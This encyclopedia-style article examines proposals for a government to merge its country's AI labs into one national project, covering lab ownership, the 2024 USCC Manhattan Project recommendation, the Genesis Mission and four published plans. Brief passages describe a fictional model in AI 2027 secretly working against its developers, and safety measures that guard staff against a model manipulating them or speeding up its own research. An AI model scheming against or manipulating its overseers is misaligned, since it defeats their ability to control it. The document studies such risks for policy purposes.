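# State-Directed Merging of AI Labs into a Single National Champion

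## What merging a country's AI labs would mean

State-directed merging of AI labs is a policy by which a government brings its country's leading AI developers under one command. As of December 2026, several rival companies in the United States and several in China build frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest capability of the day. Either government could order its companies to merge, or induce them to with money, chips or the threat of harsher measures. Neither has done so. Advocates usually cite as precedent the Manhattan Project, the wartime project that built the American atomic bomb. In 2024 a US government commission asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

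A merger, or consolidation, puts the staff, computing power and models of several labs under one command, regardless of who owns the combined lab. Many corporate deals don't do this. When SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought his AI lab xAI, the lab's owner changed but the number of frontier labs stayed the same.

### The labs and their owners

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three "frontier champions" in the United States and "a rotating cast of dozens" in China. The American three are presumably OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have the strongest public models. xAI and Meta also train their own large models.

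A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI because it alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. But it held only 26 per cent of the shares when the company finished reorganizing in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 without settling on a date, according to Wehner (2026) in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.

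Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, in what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls the largest share offering in history. Buying those shares does not bring control of the firm. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for the sale, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the firm, elects the majority of the board. Most of the non-voting shares belong to strategic business partners.

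Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group are parts of large listed companies. xAI is too, since its owner, SpaceX, went public in June. But Elon Musk controls SpaceX. He held 85.1 per cent of its votes before the listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and SpaceX warned investors in its *S-1/A* that he would still control the outcome of shareholder votes afterwards.

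These rivals have financial ties to one another. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all taken stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI. SpaceX, which owns one lab, has a contract worth $1.25 billion a month to supply another, Anthropic, with compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models). These ties do not amount to a merger, because neither a shareholder without votes nor a compute supplier can tell a lab what to build.

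*Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, lists five Chinese developers with a growing following abroad: the internet company Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and four firms that started out smaller (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and MiniMax). Tencent and ByteDance also build models. Three big companies from other parts of the technology industry have begun developing language models too, according to Osawa in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*. For American readers, Osawa compares this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all doing the same.

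The Chinese state has recently become an investor in DeepSeek. The company raised about 51 billion yuan in June 2026 and a further 105.5 billion (roughly $16 billion) in a second round that autumn. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that the second round's investors included some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. State investors supplied 27 per cent of that round, up from 2 per cent of the first, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's figures. The second round valued the whole company at about 615.5 billion yuan, so the state's 27 per cent of the round bought less than 5 per cent of DeepSeek.

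The money also gave outside investors little say in DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, led the first round with some 20 billion yuan of his own, and Jiang (2026) connects that decision with his hold on the company in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026), a breakdown of the second round's 31 backers, explains that outside investors in both rounds invested through partnerships that carry no votes in DeepSeek. The one exception in the first round was the national AI fund, which invested about 980 million yuan outside that arrangement.

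In both countries, very few people control several of the leading labs. A government that wanted to persuade the labs to merge rather than force them would have to win over Musk, Liang, the board of one foundation, and Anthropic's founders and trustees. It could not get the same result by quietly buying shares.

### A ladder of state involvement

Governments have many ways to influence AI labs, and most leave the labs separate. From the lightest to the heaviest:

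1. Regulation sets rules for every lab. President Biden's executive order of 2023 obliged companies to notify the government before training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to disclose what their safety testers found. The order lapsed in January 2025, when the next administration reversed it.
2. Contracts make the state a customer. A defence ministry might pay a lab to adapt a model for its intelligence analysts, and would then have a say over that product but not over the rest of the lab's work.
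3. An equity stake makes the state a part-owner. President Trump said in June 2026 that the federal government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund.
4. Control over use lets the state decide who may have a model. A government might forbid a lab to sell its newest system abroad, or to anyone missing from an approved list, while the lab kept its owners, its staff and its profits.
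5. Nationalization means that the state takes ownership or full control of a firm. Washington could, for example, buy out the shareholders of OpenAI and Anthropic and run the two as separate public bodies.
6. A single project leaves only one organisation in the country that may, or can, develop frontier AI. Hastings-Woodhouse's report examines one version, in which the US government centralizes AGI development under its direct control.

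A government can take the rungs in any order and be on several at once. China's national AI fund owns part of DeepSeek, which may also be subject to government rules or contracts. The fifth rung would be expensive if the government paid the market price. Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading.

The ladder measures how much control the state has over the labs. It is a poor guide to the number of labs, since only the last rung requires there to be just one.

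### Ownership and merger are separate questions

Public debate often conflates the two questions. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a technology this dangerous cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. This objection is about who owns the labs, so public ownership of five competing labs would address it as well as public ownership of one. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects to central management and government ownership together, although a state can have either without the other. Combining the possible answers to the two questions gives four arrangements.

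| | Several labs | One lab |
|---|---|---|
| Private owners | The American labs in December 2026 | A private monopoly that takes government orders |
| State owner | Public companies that compete with one another | A government project on the model of the atomic bomb |

The Chinese state commonly owns companies that compete with each other. It controls both China Mobile and China Telecom, which sell competing telephone services. Both companies also invested in DeepSeek's second funding round, each through its own investment arm. If Beijing took over every Chinese AI lab, it could likewise run them as competitors.

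The private monopoly is less familiar, but American law may allow the government to create one. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The government might use it to make companies accept contracts for a central project, and then direct so much of the country's compute to that project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would keep their shareholders, but Hastings-Woodhouse writes that the result could look much like nationalization in practice. Hastings-Woodhouse also notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act would allow this without the involvement of Congress or the courts.

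A national champion is a firm that a government favours, through subsidies, public orders or protection from foreign rivals, so that it can compete for the country. A firm can be large and favoured without being state-owned or formed by a merger. A country may have one champion or several, and a champion may still have to compete for customers at home. Gul uses the word more loosely when referring to three American champions, meaning firms that lead their field.

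### Counting firms and counting states

People who worry about mergers often ask how many "poles" of AI power the world will have. A pole is a decision-maker that can field frontier AI without anyone else's permission. Access to a good model doesn't make someone a pole. Developers around the world downloaded Alibaba's open Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months, according to Zhang, and can keep using their copies. But Alibaba decides whether to make another Qwen and whether to give that one away too.

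The United States has about five AI developers at or near the frontier, and China has at least seven. Merging all the American labs would reduce the total number of developers by about four, but the number of countries with frontier developers would still be two.

Counting firms as separate poles assumes that they can act against their government's wishes, for example that OpenAI can release a model when the US government would rather it did not. If the government decides who may use each new system, as on the fourth rung of the ladder, five companies may together make up a single pole, so the number of poles can fall without a merger. Counting states instead assumes that every lab will do what its government tells it. Musk's and Liang's control over their companies is some reason to doubt this in normal times, but it would matter less if a government were ready to use compulsion.

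A third convention is to count blocs of countries. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), one of the fuller treatments of the subject, considers "western" development as a whole. This leaves open whether a lab in an allied country would be part of the American project, a separate pole, or neither.

### Why the number of labs may matter

Forethought's note describes three things that could change when several projects become one. The first is who holds power. Independent labs have the expertise to notice when a rival is misusing its systems and a motive to expose it, and they compete to sell advanced AI to everyone else. The second is racing, since a developer that fears being overtaken has reason to hurry and neglect safety. The third is the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model,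 and each additional lab gives a thief another set of defences to try. In a report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, the think tank RAND found that private companies may need their government's help to keep out a determined foreign state.

Supporters of merging say that a single project could pool the country's compute, move faster than any of the labs could alone, and have the strongest security the state can provide. They also say it would have less reason to cut corners because it would have no domestic rival.

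Opponents reply that a merger would end the competition that produces new ideas, spreads access and leads labs to check one another's work. It would also concentrate extraordinary power in one organisation close to the government, which at worst could help a small group seize and keep control of the country.

Forethought's best guess was that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. But Forethought called the question very unclear and said nobody should be confident that centralizing would be good.

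## The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project for AI

Congress set up the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects American national security. Party leaders in the House and Senate appoint its twelve members, who hold hearings, receive classified briefings and send Congress a list of recommendations. The commission has no power to spend money on AI or give orders to companies.

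The first of 32 recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), released that November, is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All twelve members of the commission approved the report. *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, a commentary that calls the commission "well-respected in Washington", says every AI policy researcher's phone lit up at once.

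### Contracts and a place at the front of the queue

One of the recommendation's two specific measures is for Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and funding to go with it, for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". Congress usually approves money one year at a time, and an agency generally can't promise a supplier money that Congress hasn't yet approved. Multiyear authority loosens this rule. The Navy uses it to order several years' worth of submarines in one contract, so that shipyards can hire workers and buy steel in advance. With the same authority, the government could promise a cloud company years of purchases before the company started building a data centre.

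Under the other measure, the secretary of defence would give a "DX Rating" to items in the AI industry's supply chain. The rating belongs to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules that lets the Pentagon put its orders ahead of a supplier's other orders. DX orders take priority over those with the lower rating, DO, and both take priority over unrated commercial orders. A company that receives a rated order must normally accept it, rearrange its schedule to deliver on time, and pass the rating on to its own suppliers, who must do the same. Only the secretary of defence or the deputy secretary can approve a DX rating, and they do so sparingly because the priority means little if too many orders have it. In 2007 the Pentagon gave the rating to the armoured trucks that protected American troops in Iraq from roadside bombs.

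If the AGI project and an ordinary cloud company both wanted the next 100,000 chips from Nvidia, the project would get them first under a DX rating. The rating would work the same way for American makers of turbines and transformers. It would do less to increase the supply of chips, because it doesn't bind factories in Taiwan. Nvidia and AMD design most advanced AI chips, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost all of them, according to the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter of the report behind the recommendation.

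Neither measure would merge the labs. The contracts would go to multiple companies, and the DX rating would apply to goods rather than firms. The recommendation doesn't cover who would own the resulting AGI, who would command the project, or whether participants could keep building their own models. It also doesn't mention safety. In the Reuters report *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Tong noted that the commission stressed partnerships between government and business but offered no specific investment strategy. The commission did not ask the president to favour one lab, though a president could use the money and the ratings to do so until the others fell behind.

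When the USCC has wanted things combined, it has said so explicitly. The same chapter urges the government to "vertically integrate" in quantum technology, meaning to bring together successive stages of development and production. In its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), the USCC asked Congress to put the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the Treasury's sanctions office and a State Department office into a single agency.

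Senator Mark Warner had separately raised the idea of merging the AI labs. While he chaired the Senate intelligence committee, he wondered aloud at an AI conference whether the United States should merge OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and perhaps Amazon for the sake of national security. He said the country had not had "three Manhattan Projects", adding, "we had one". The commission's own preparations included a February 2024 hearing, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), which commissioner Jacob Helberg opened. The commissioners also settled on the Manhattan Project as their example, but they did not call for merging the labs.

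The commission also left the goal unclear. It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, then adds that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A machine that only matched a competent person would meet the first part of this definition but not the second. The ambiguity would matter in a contract, because the parties need to know when the work is finished. The trade publication MeriTalk quoted a version in which AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, so the commission seems to have corrected its leading recommendation after releasing it.

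### How far the wartime comparison holds

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time. Chessen and Martell (2025) estimate in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that this was roughly 0.4 per cent of national output a year, equivalent to $100 billion a year today. In the 1940s only a government would have paid so much for such an uncertain result. AI companies already raise money on a comparable scale. SpaceX's compute contract with Anthropic alone is worth $15 billion a year.

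Private investors fund AI because it has customers, whereas nuclear fission had none in 1942. The essay *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* argues that in peacetime, without military funding, reactors would have appeared much more slowly, and mainly for research. The wartime government therefore had no nuclear industry to take over. A government that merged the AI labs today would have to deal with their shareholders, customers and released products, and it could not recall the open models that people around the world have downloaded.

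The Army ran the bomb project through a branch of its Corps of Engineers called the Manhattan Engineer District. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, reported to him. About 125,000 people worked on the project at its peak in 1944. Most of them built or operated plants, and few knew what the plants were for. Their nearest equivalents in AI are the people who build data centres and power stations, and these people already work for private companies.

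Industrial firms did much of the work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, for a fee of one dollar above its costs. Union Carbide ran one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and an Eastman Kodak subsidiary ran another. According to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, the state was firmly in control even though contractors such as DuPont and Chrysler took part. But the Army did not merge the contractors, which kept their shareholders and other businesses and lent the project their engineers and factories.

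An AI project that closely copied the Manhattan Project would thus make OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contractors on a government project under a single director. The labs would have merged, without any company being sold, if the director took command of their main research teams, chips and models, but not if they only supplied parts of the project and kept developing rival models on their own.

Warner's single project also pursued several methods at once. Nobody knew which way of making bomb fuel would work, so the project's leaders paid for four. Three plants at Oak Ridge separated the rare, fissile kind of uranium from the common kind: one with magnets, one by forcing gas through porous barriers, and one with heat. The reactors at Hanford made plutonium. No uranium method proved good enough alone, and by 1945 the three plants worked in sequence, each further enriching the uranium from the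 one before. Los Alamos also benefited from having an alternative. In the summer of 1944, its scientists found that their simple gun-type design would not work with plutonium, so they turned to implosion, which a small group had been studying.

This weakens the objection that a merged AI lab would have to commit to a single approach. Its director could fund competing teams, but could also stop funding them, whereas today a researcher who disagrees with OpenAI's approach can try another at Anthropic or start a new company.

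The wartime project's struggle for scarce supplies is the part that carries over best to AI. Within days of taking charge, Groves obtained authority to use AAA, then the highest priority rating. Its modern counterpart is the DX rating. Like the bomb, frontier AI needs huge plants, a great deal of electricity, and equipment that other buyers also want. A government can help with all three without merging labs.

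The Manhattan Project's secrecy would be harder to reproduce in AI. Researchers have already published many of their methods, and millions of people use the resulting systems every day. Even the original project leaked. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, which tested a copy in 1949.

### Was there a race to win?

Helberg defended the recommendation by telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The report offers little support for this claim. Its nearly 800 pages mention AGI only in the recommendation to pursue it. The USCC chapter describes heavy Chinese government spending on technology in general, including more than $150 billion on semiconductors since 2014, and a goal dating from 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030. Neither policy requires a crash programme for AGI. The chapter also puts the United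 States ahead in advanced chips, total compute and AI models, and describes China's success in AI as "mixed".

Critics compared Helberg's claim with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four, while the United States had dozens. The chapter also refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, which suggests it was written with little technical help.

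Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, gave a defence that doesn't depend on knowing Beijing's plans. He said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that AGI seemed to be where everyone was heading and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. If the first country to build AGI gained a lasting advantage, even a country already ahead would have reason to hurry. His argument therefore depends on whether the advantage would last. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, although the United States kept a large lead in numbers well into the 1960s.

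Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, want the United States to lead in AGI but don't think being first would be decisive. They consider the idea of a "wonder weapon" a dangerous legacy of the Manhattan Project. They expect AGI to be more like a general-purpose technology, so the country that gains most will be the one that uses it throughout its economy. They add that an infrastructure race might favor China, which planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was expanding its electricity generation five times as fast as the United States.

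The commission's later research lends them some support. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how Chinese manufacturers use open AI models and collect data that helps improve later models. Open models also reduce the compute needed to deploy AI, so limits on China's access to training chips may not prevent it from gaining an advantage this way. An American AGI project would not prevent this either, at least until the AGI was good enough to make up for the factory data the United States lacks.

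A race might also provoke the behaviour the commission feared. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among those opposing such a project. Schmidt and his co-authors argued that China would respond to an American attempt to monopolize superintelligence, possibly by sabotaging it.

### Public trust and the nuclear analogy

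Chessen and Martell also worry about public opinion. They count only 11 deaths from nuclear power in the United States in 70 years, and blame its unpopularity partly on its association with the bomb. They expect that secret, military and highly centralized AGI development would make people similarly suspicious of AI, and would put power in the hands of a few. They would prefer a programme modelled on Apollo that funds AI education, civilian uses of AI, safety research, energy, and technical approaches that companies neglect.

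This is a better argument against the Manhattan Project as a model than against what the commission requested. The commission's two measures require neither secrecy nor a military laboratory, though the secretary of defence would issue the ratings. Apollo was also centralized, with a single agency, NASA, directing many contractors much as Groves had. Unlike the Manhattan Project, it was civilian, public and peaceful. If a government merged the AI labs on the model of Apollo, people worried about concentrated power would still have reason to object.

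*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) considers how nuclear comparisons mislead policymakers. A president who orders a nuclear strike could kill millions within half an hour, whereas any harm from an AI company head's decision to release a model comes later, from the people who use it. Rules about who may authorize a release are therefore not enough for AI. Gibbons does find the comparison useful in one respect, because it draws attention to how much responsibility rests with individuals such as Sam Altman at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic. A merger of AI labs would leave that responsibility with even fewer people.

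The analogy may still be worth keeping. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on subjects from early development to treaties and domestic safety rules. It concludes that historical comparisons can inform policy even when the technologies differ considerably. The wartime project is useful for questions about priority ratings, contractors and parallel research, but it is a poor guide to taking over an industry that already has owners and customers.

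### What Washington did instead

Congress had not created the project by December 2026. Lawmakers often fail to act on the commission's proposals, according to *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In its 2025 report, the commission called for a large national effort on quantum technology, as described in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

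The Manhattan Project slogan caught on more than the recommendation itself. Gibbons recounts that in February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and put the Energy Department in charge. The department fits the comparison because it oversees Los Alamos and the other national laboratories that grew out of the wartime project.

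But the Genesis Mission aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). It is not a project to build AGI. The Department of Energy selected nearly 300 projects in July 2026 (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). In October it made 12 larger awards, averaging about $13 million and totaling $159 million. The winners include a company that will simulate a fusion device, a university team that will expand a database of RNA structures, and a national laboratory that will design microchips for use in space (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

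The mission also leaves the AI labs as they were. Companies, universities and national laboratories lead its projects, and about 70 organisations belong to its consortium. AI companies contribute access to their models, so the government depends on the labs' products instead of directing their research. The South China Morning Post article compares the state to a tenant that used to be the owner. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* objects that the government was choosing its corporate partners before setting the terms for ownership and commercial use of the results. This could turn the mission into a way of favouring particular companies, but that would still be far from merging them.

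The mission's funding is small compared with the Manhattan Project's. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that the mission had no defined budget when it began. The White House promised $5 billion in July 2026, but planned to take it from NASA, the National Science Foundation and other agencies while total federal research funding was due to fall. Companies have pledged another $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Even if the mission spent all $7.5 billion in one year, that would be less than a tenth of Chessen and Martell's modern equivalent of a year of Manhattan Project spending.

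Congress has been reluctant to add much money. Both chambers rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. In November 2026 the Senate's appropriations committee proposed at most $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that it was "limited by funding" and could not reach its intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own. The department's temporary funding was due to expire on 11 December, and lawmakers had until then to agree on a figure.

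## Detailed plans for a single American project

Between June 2024 and September 2025, writers outside government published four documents on ownership and command, which the commission had left open. Two are mainly predictions, and the other two contain advice on how to run a single project if the government starts one.

### A merger the labs accept under pressure

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the earliest of the four, *IV. The Project*, as a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because it would not leave superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) to a start-up. He says he is mainly describing what will happen, but he also argues that a government project is the only sane option.

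He expects Washington to change its mind suddenly, as it did over Covid-19. In late February 2020 few officials took the virus seriously. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of national output. With AI, the shock might be a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading labs. He expects this around 2026 or 2027.

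The labs would then merge "voluntarily", a word he puts in quotation marks. The precedent he gives is the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. He pictures a joint venture between the labs, the big cloud companies and the government, perhaps arranged through defence contracts, in which the companies would have roughly the same relationship with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Allied democracies would join a coalition, much as Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear work during the Second World War.

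Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow for a period when AI systems would be rapidly improving their own successors. He imagines leaders with ambiguous safety results who must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the current model. He doesn't want a chief executive to make that decision alone. He would rather rely on the courts, laws and military norms that have restrained American governments for centuries. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials but doesn't name a department to run it.

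The companies could return to business once the danger had passed. Boeing built long-range bombers with the military before using the technology in its 707 airliner, and Aschenbrenner expects the labs to develop civilian products in the same way. But Boeing remained a separate company, while a lab in the joint venture would have handed over its best researchers and models. He doesn't explain how the partners would divide them up again.

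The merger itself is the weakest part of the plan. The 2023 commitments required little of the companies, whereas a merger could take away the business their investors had paid for. Covid is also a weak precedent, because Congress was giving companies money, not asking rivals to combine. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the predictions against events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the technology predictions had come true or were on course, but the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions, and no coalition had formed. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so he could still be right.

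### A partnership built around security

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the company Gladstone AI spent a year studying how a national project could work, and interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals, constitutional lawyers and builders of data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) concludes that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. If so, the United States has no real lead, and faster American research may help China at least as much as it helps the United States. Their plan is therefore to secure the labs before speeding up research.

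Outsiders can't easily check this conclusion because much of the evidence comes from unnamed insiders and parts of the published text are blacked out. The text does cite some public cases, such as that of a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. These cases show that China has stolen from some companies, but not that it has access to all of them.

"America's Superintelligence Project" (April 2025) argues against waiting for a crisis. It says the government might need to start building a secure data centre within months, because several teams had provisionally concluded that no existing one could be made secure enough. The new site would be far from any city, with vetted staff and trusted suppliers. Intelligence officers would look for spies inside the project and disrupt rival projects abroad. This might provoke retaliation, but the paper argues that private companies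 close to superintelligence would provoke it too. The project would also use too much electricity for the government to keep it secret.

Harris and Harris say that if one department oversaw the project, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, nuclear security and large infrastructure. The labs would do the daily work, while officials would supervise and closely monitor security, the control of AI systems and the chain of command. Most of the specialists Harris and Harris interviewed, including some in government, doubted that officials could run such a fast-moving project.

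That chain of command would be partly modeled on the one for nuclear weapons. Several people would have to approve each major decision independently, though lower-ranking people could make a few urgent ones. Overseers would talk directly to researchers, because the authors heard repeatedly that labs filter what they tell the government. If a model became persuasive enough, nobody on the project would be allowed to question it alone.

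Harris and Harris want private investors to keep paying for more capable models, rather than relying on Congress for trillions of dollars as Aschenbrenner does, because private spending is already so large. The largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI, equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. In return, investors would get a share of the profits from any models that the project can safely sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. Congress would let the project carry unspent money from one year to the next, so that budget disputes could not freeze the project.

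Under the proposal, the companies would divide the revenue according to their market values when the labs merge. If one were worth $2 trillion and another $1 trillion, the first would receive twice as much. This would be simple for OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google's market value includes its search business and SpaceX's includes its rockets. Someone would have to estimate the value of their AI labs separately, and every company would have reason to dispute the estimate. The proposal also warns that large companies might capture their regulator, and says that only the largest labs may be able to take part.

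Timing is a more serious problem. Harris and Harris think Congress would probably not pay for the whole project until AI had shown abilities so dangerous that it was too late to build the project securely. They propose private funding to get around this, but investors would still have to accept a single project, with its security costs and delays, before the emergency that would justify it.

### Emergency powers that move compute to one lab

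The best-known account of an American merger is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It describes the arrival of superintelligence month by month, with an invented American company, OpenBrain, narrowly ahead of an invented Chinese one, DeepCent. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues present it as a forecast and say they do not endorse many of the choices in it. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, recommends in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that the government learn more about AI and prepare to coordinate with adversaries.

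China is the first to merge its labs in the scenario, because it is short of chips and merging lets it use them better. In mid-2026 it has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, and its leader begins to nationalize AI research. Companies start by sharing ideas. By the end of the year they also share model weights and divide tasks between their data centres, and within about a year the best researchers have joined a collective under DeepCent. The collective uses almost half of China's AI compute at first, and more than 80 per cent of new chips go to a single site beside a nuclear power station. By August 2027 DeepCent uses nearly all the country's compute, but this is still only 10 per cent of the world's total, half of what OpenBrain has.

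The American merger happens in November 2027, in the slower of the scenario's two endings. OpenBrain's researchers have found signs that their best model is secretly working against them, and a whistleblower has told the press. The government expands its contract with the company to create a joint oversight committee, which votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain switches to a model that is easier to monitor but speeds up AI research only 20-fold instead of 70-fold. DeepCent, which was two months behind, begins to catch up.

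The president responds by negotiating with the heads of the other companies, then using the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five nearest American rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent. American companies together hold about 70 per cent, but Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that the remaining 20 per cent is scattered among small sites, needed for critical services, or too hard to secure.

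The rival companies' leaders and many of their staff join OpenBrain. Five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president, sit on the enlarged oversight committee, which must approve any change to the document that governs the AI's behaviour. Members can read one another's conversations with the AI, so that none can secretly use it to plot against the rest. The scenario leaves open whether the committee eventually gives up its power or keeps it for good.

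*AI 2027* gives merging a purpose that the commission's recommendation lacked. OpenBrain can be more careful because it has five times its Chinese rival's compute. But the benefit comes slowly. A month after the merger, the two companies' systems are about equally capable, and the following spring OpenBrain goes ahead with superintelligence even though some of its safety researchers beg for more time.

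The merger depends on the cooperation of the rival chief executives, who file no lawsuits and accept token payments for their compute in exchange for a place in the project. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit in another note that the merger would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the executives resisted. Even if they cooperated, the public shareholders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX could sue over the sale of valuable data centres for a token sum. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, said in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the team doesn't predict full nationalization of the AI companies. He expects the government to treat them more like uranium miners.

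The authors' forecasts have changed since the scenario appeared. At the time, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but the dates by which they thought it had even odds of arriving ranged from 2028 to 2035. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his even-odds date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. The group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

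The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November 2026, made the largest change. Every author now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down substantially. Previously, the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. The scenario's own date for a superhuman AI researcher is August 2027. Political events have fallen behind the scenario's schedule, since the Chinese merger it places in mid-2026 had not happened by December 2026.

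### Rules for stopping a project

Hastings-Woodhouse starts where the other plans end, with the government already in control of a single project, and takes no position on whether it should be. Her report is about making such a project less dangerous. It proposes seven safety features:

1. Reporting rules that carry news of dangerous capabilities quickly from technical staff to leaders, and protect whistleblowers.
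2. Pause rules that set out in advance when work must stop.
3. A board with the legal power to block the training or use of a model.
4. Auditors who test the project's safety practices, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe.
5. An office that tracks other countries' progress and plans for international crises.
6. A programme to develop ways of checking that countries keep to any agreed limits on AI.
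7. Limits on how far AI systems may speed up or take over the project's own research.

She arrived at these through semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and she also looked for precedents in other dangerous work. Nobody has tried out the resulting design proposals on a project of this kind.

Under the pause rules, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as any worker at a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the production line. The halt would go through one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever called the halt would have to justify it within an hour. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would decide whether work resumed. The president could also order a halt.

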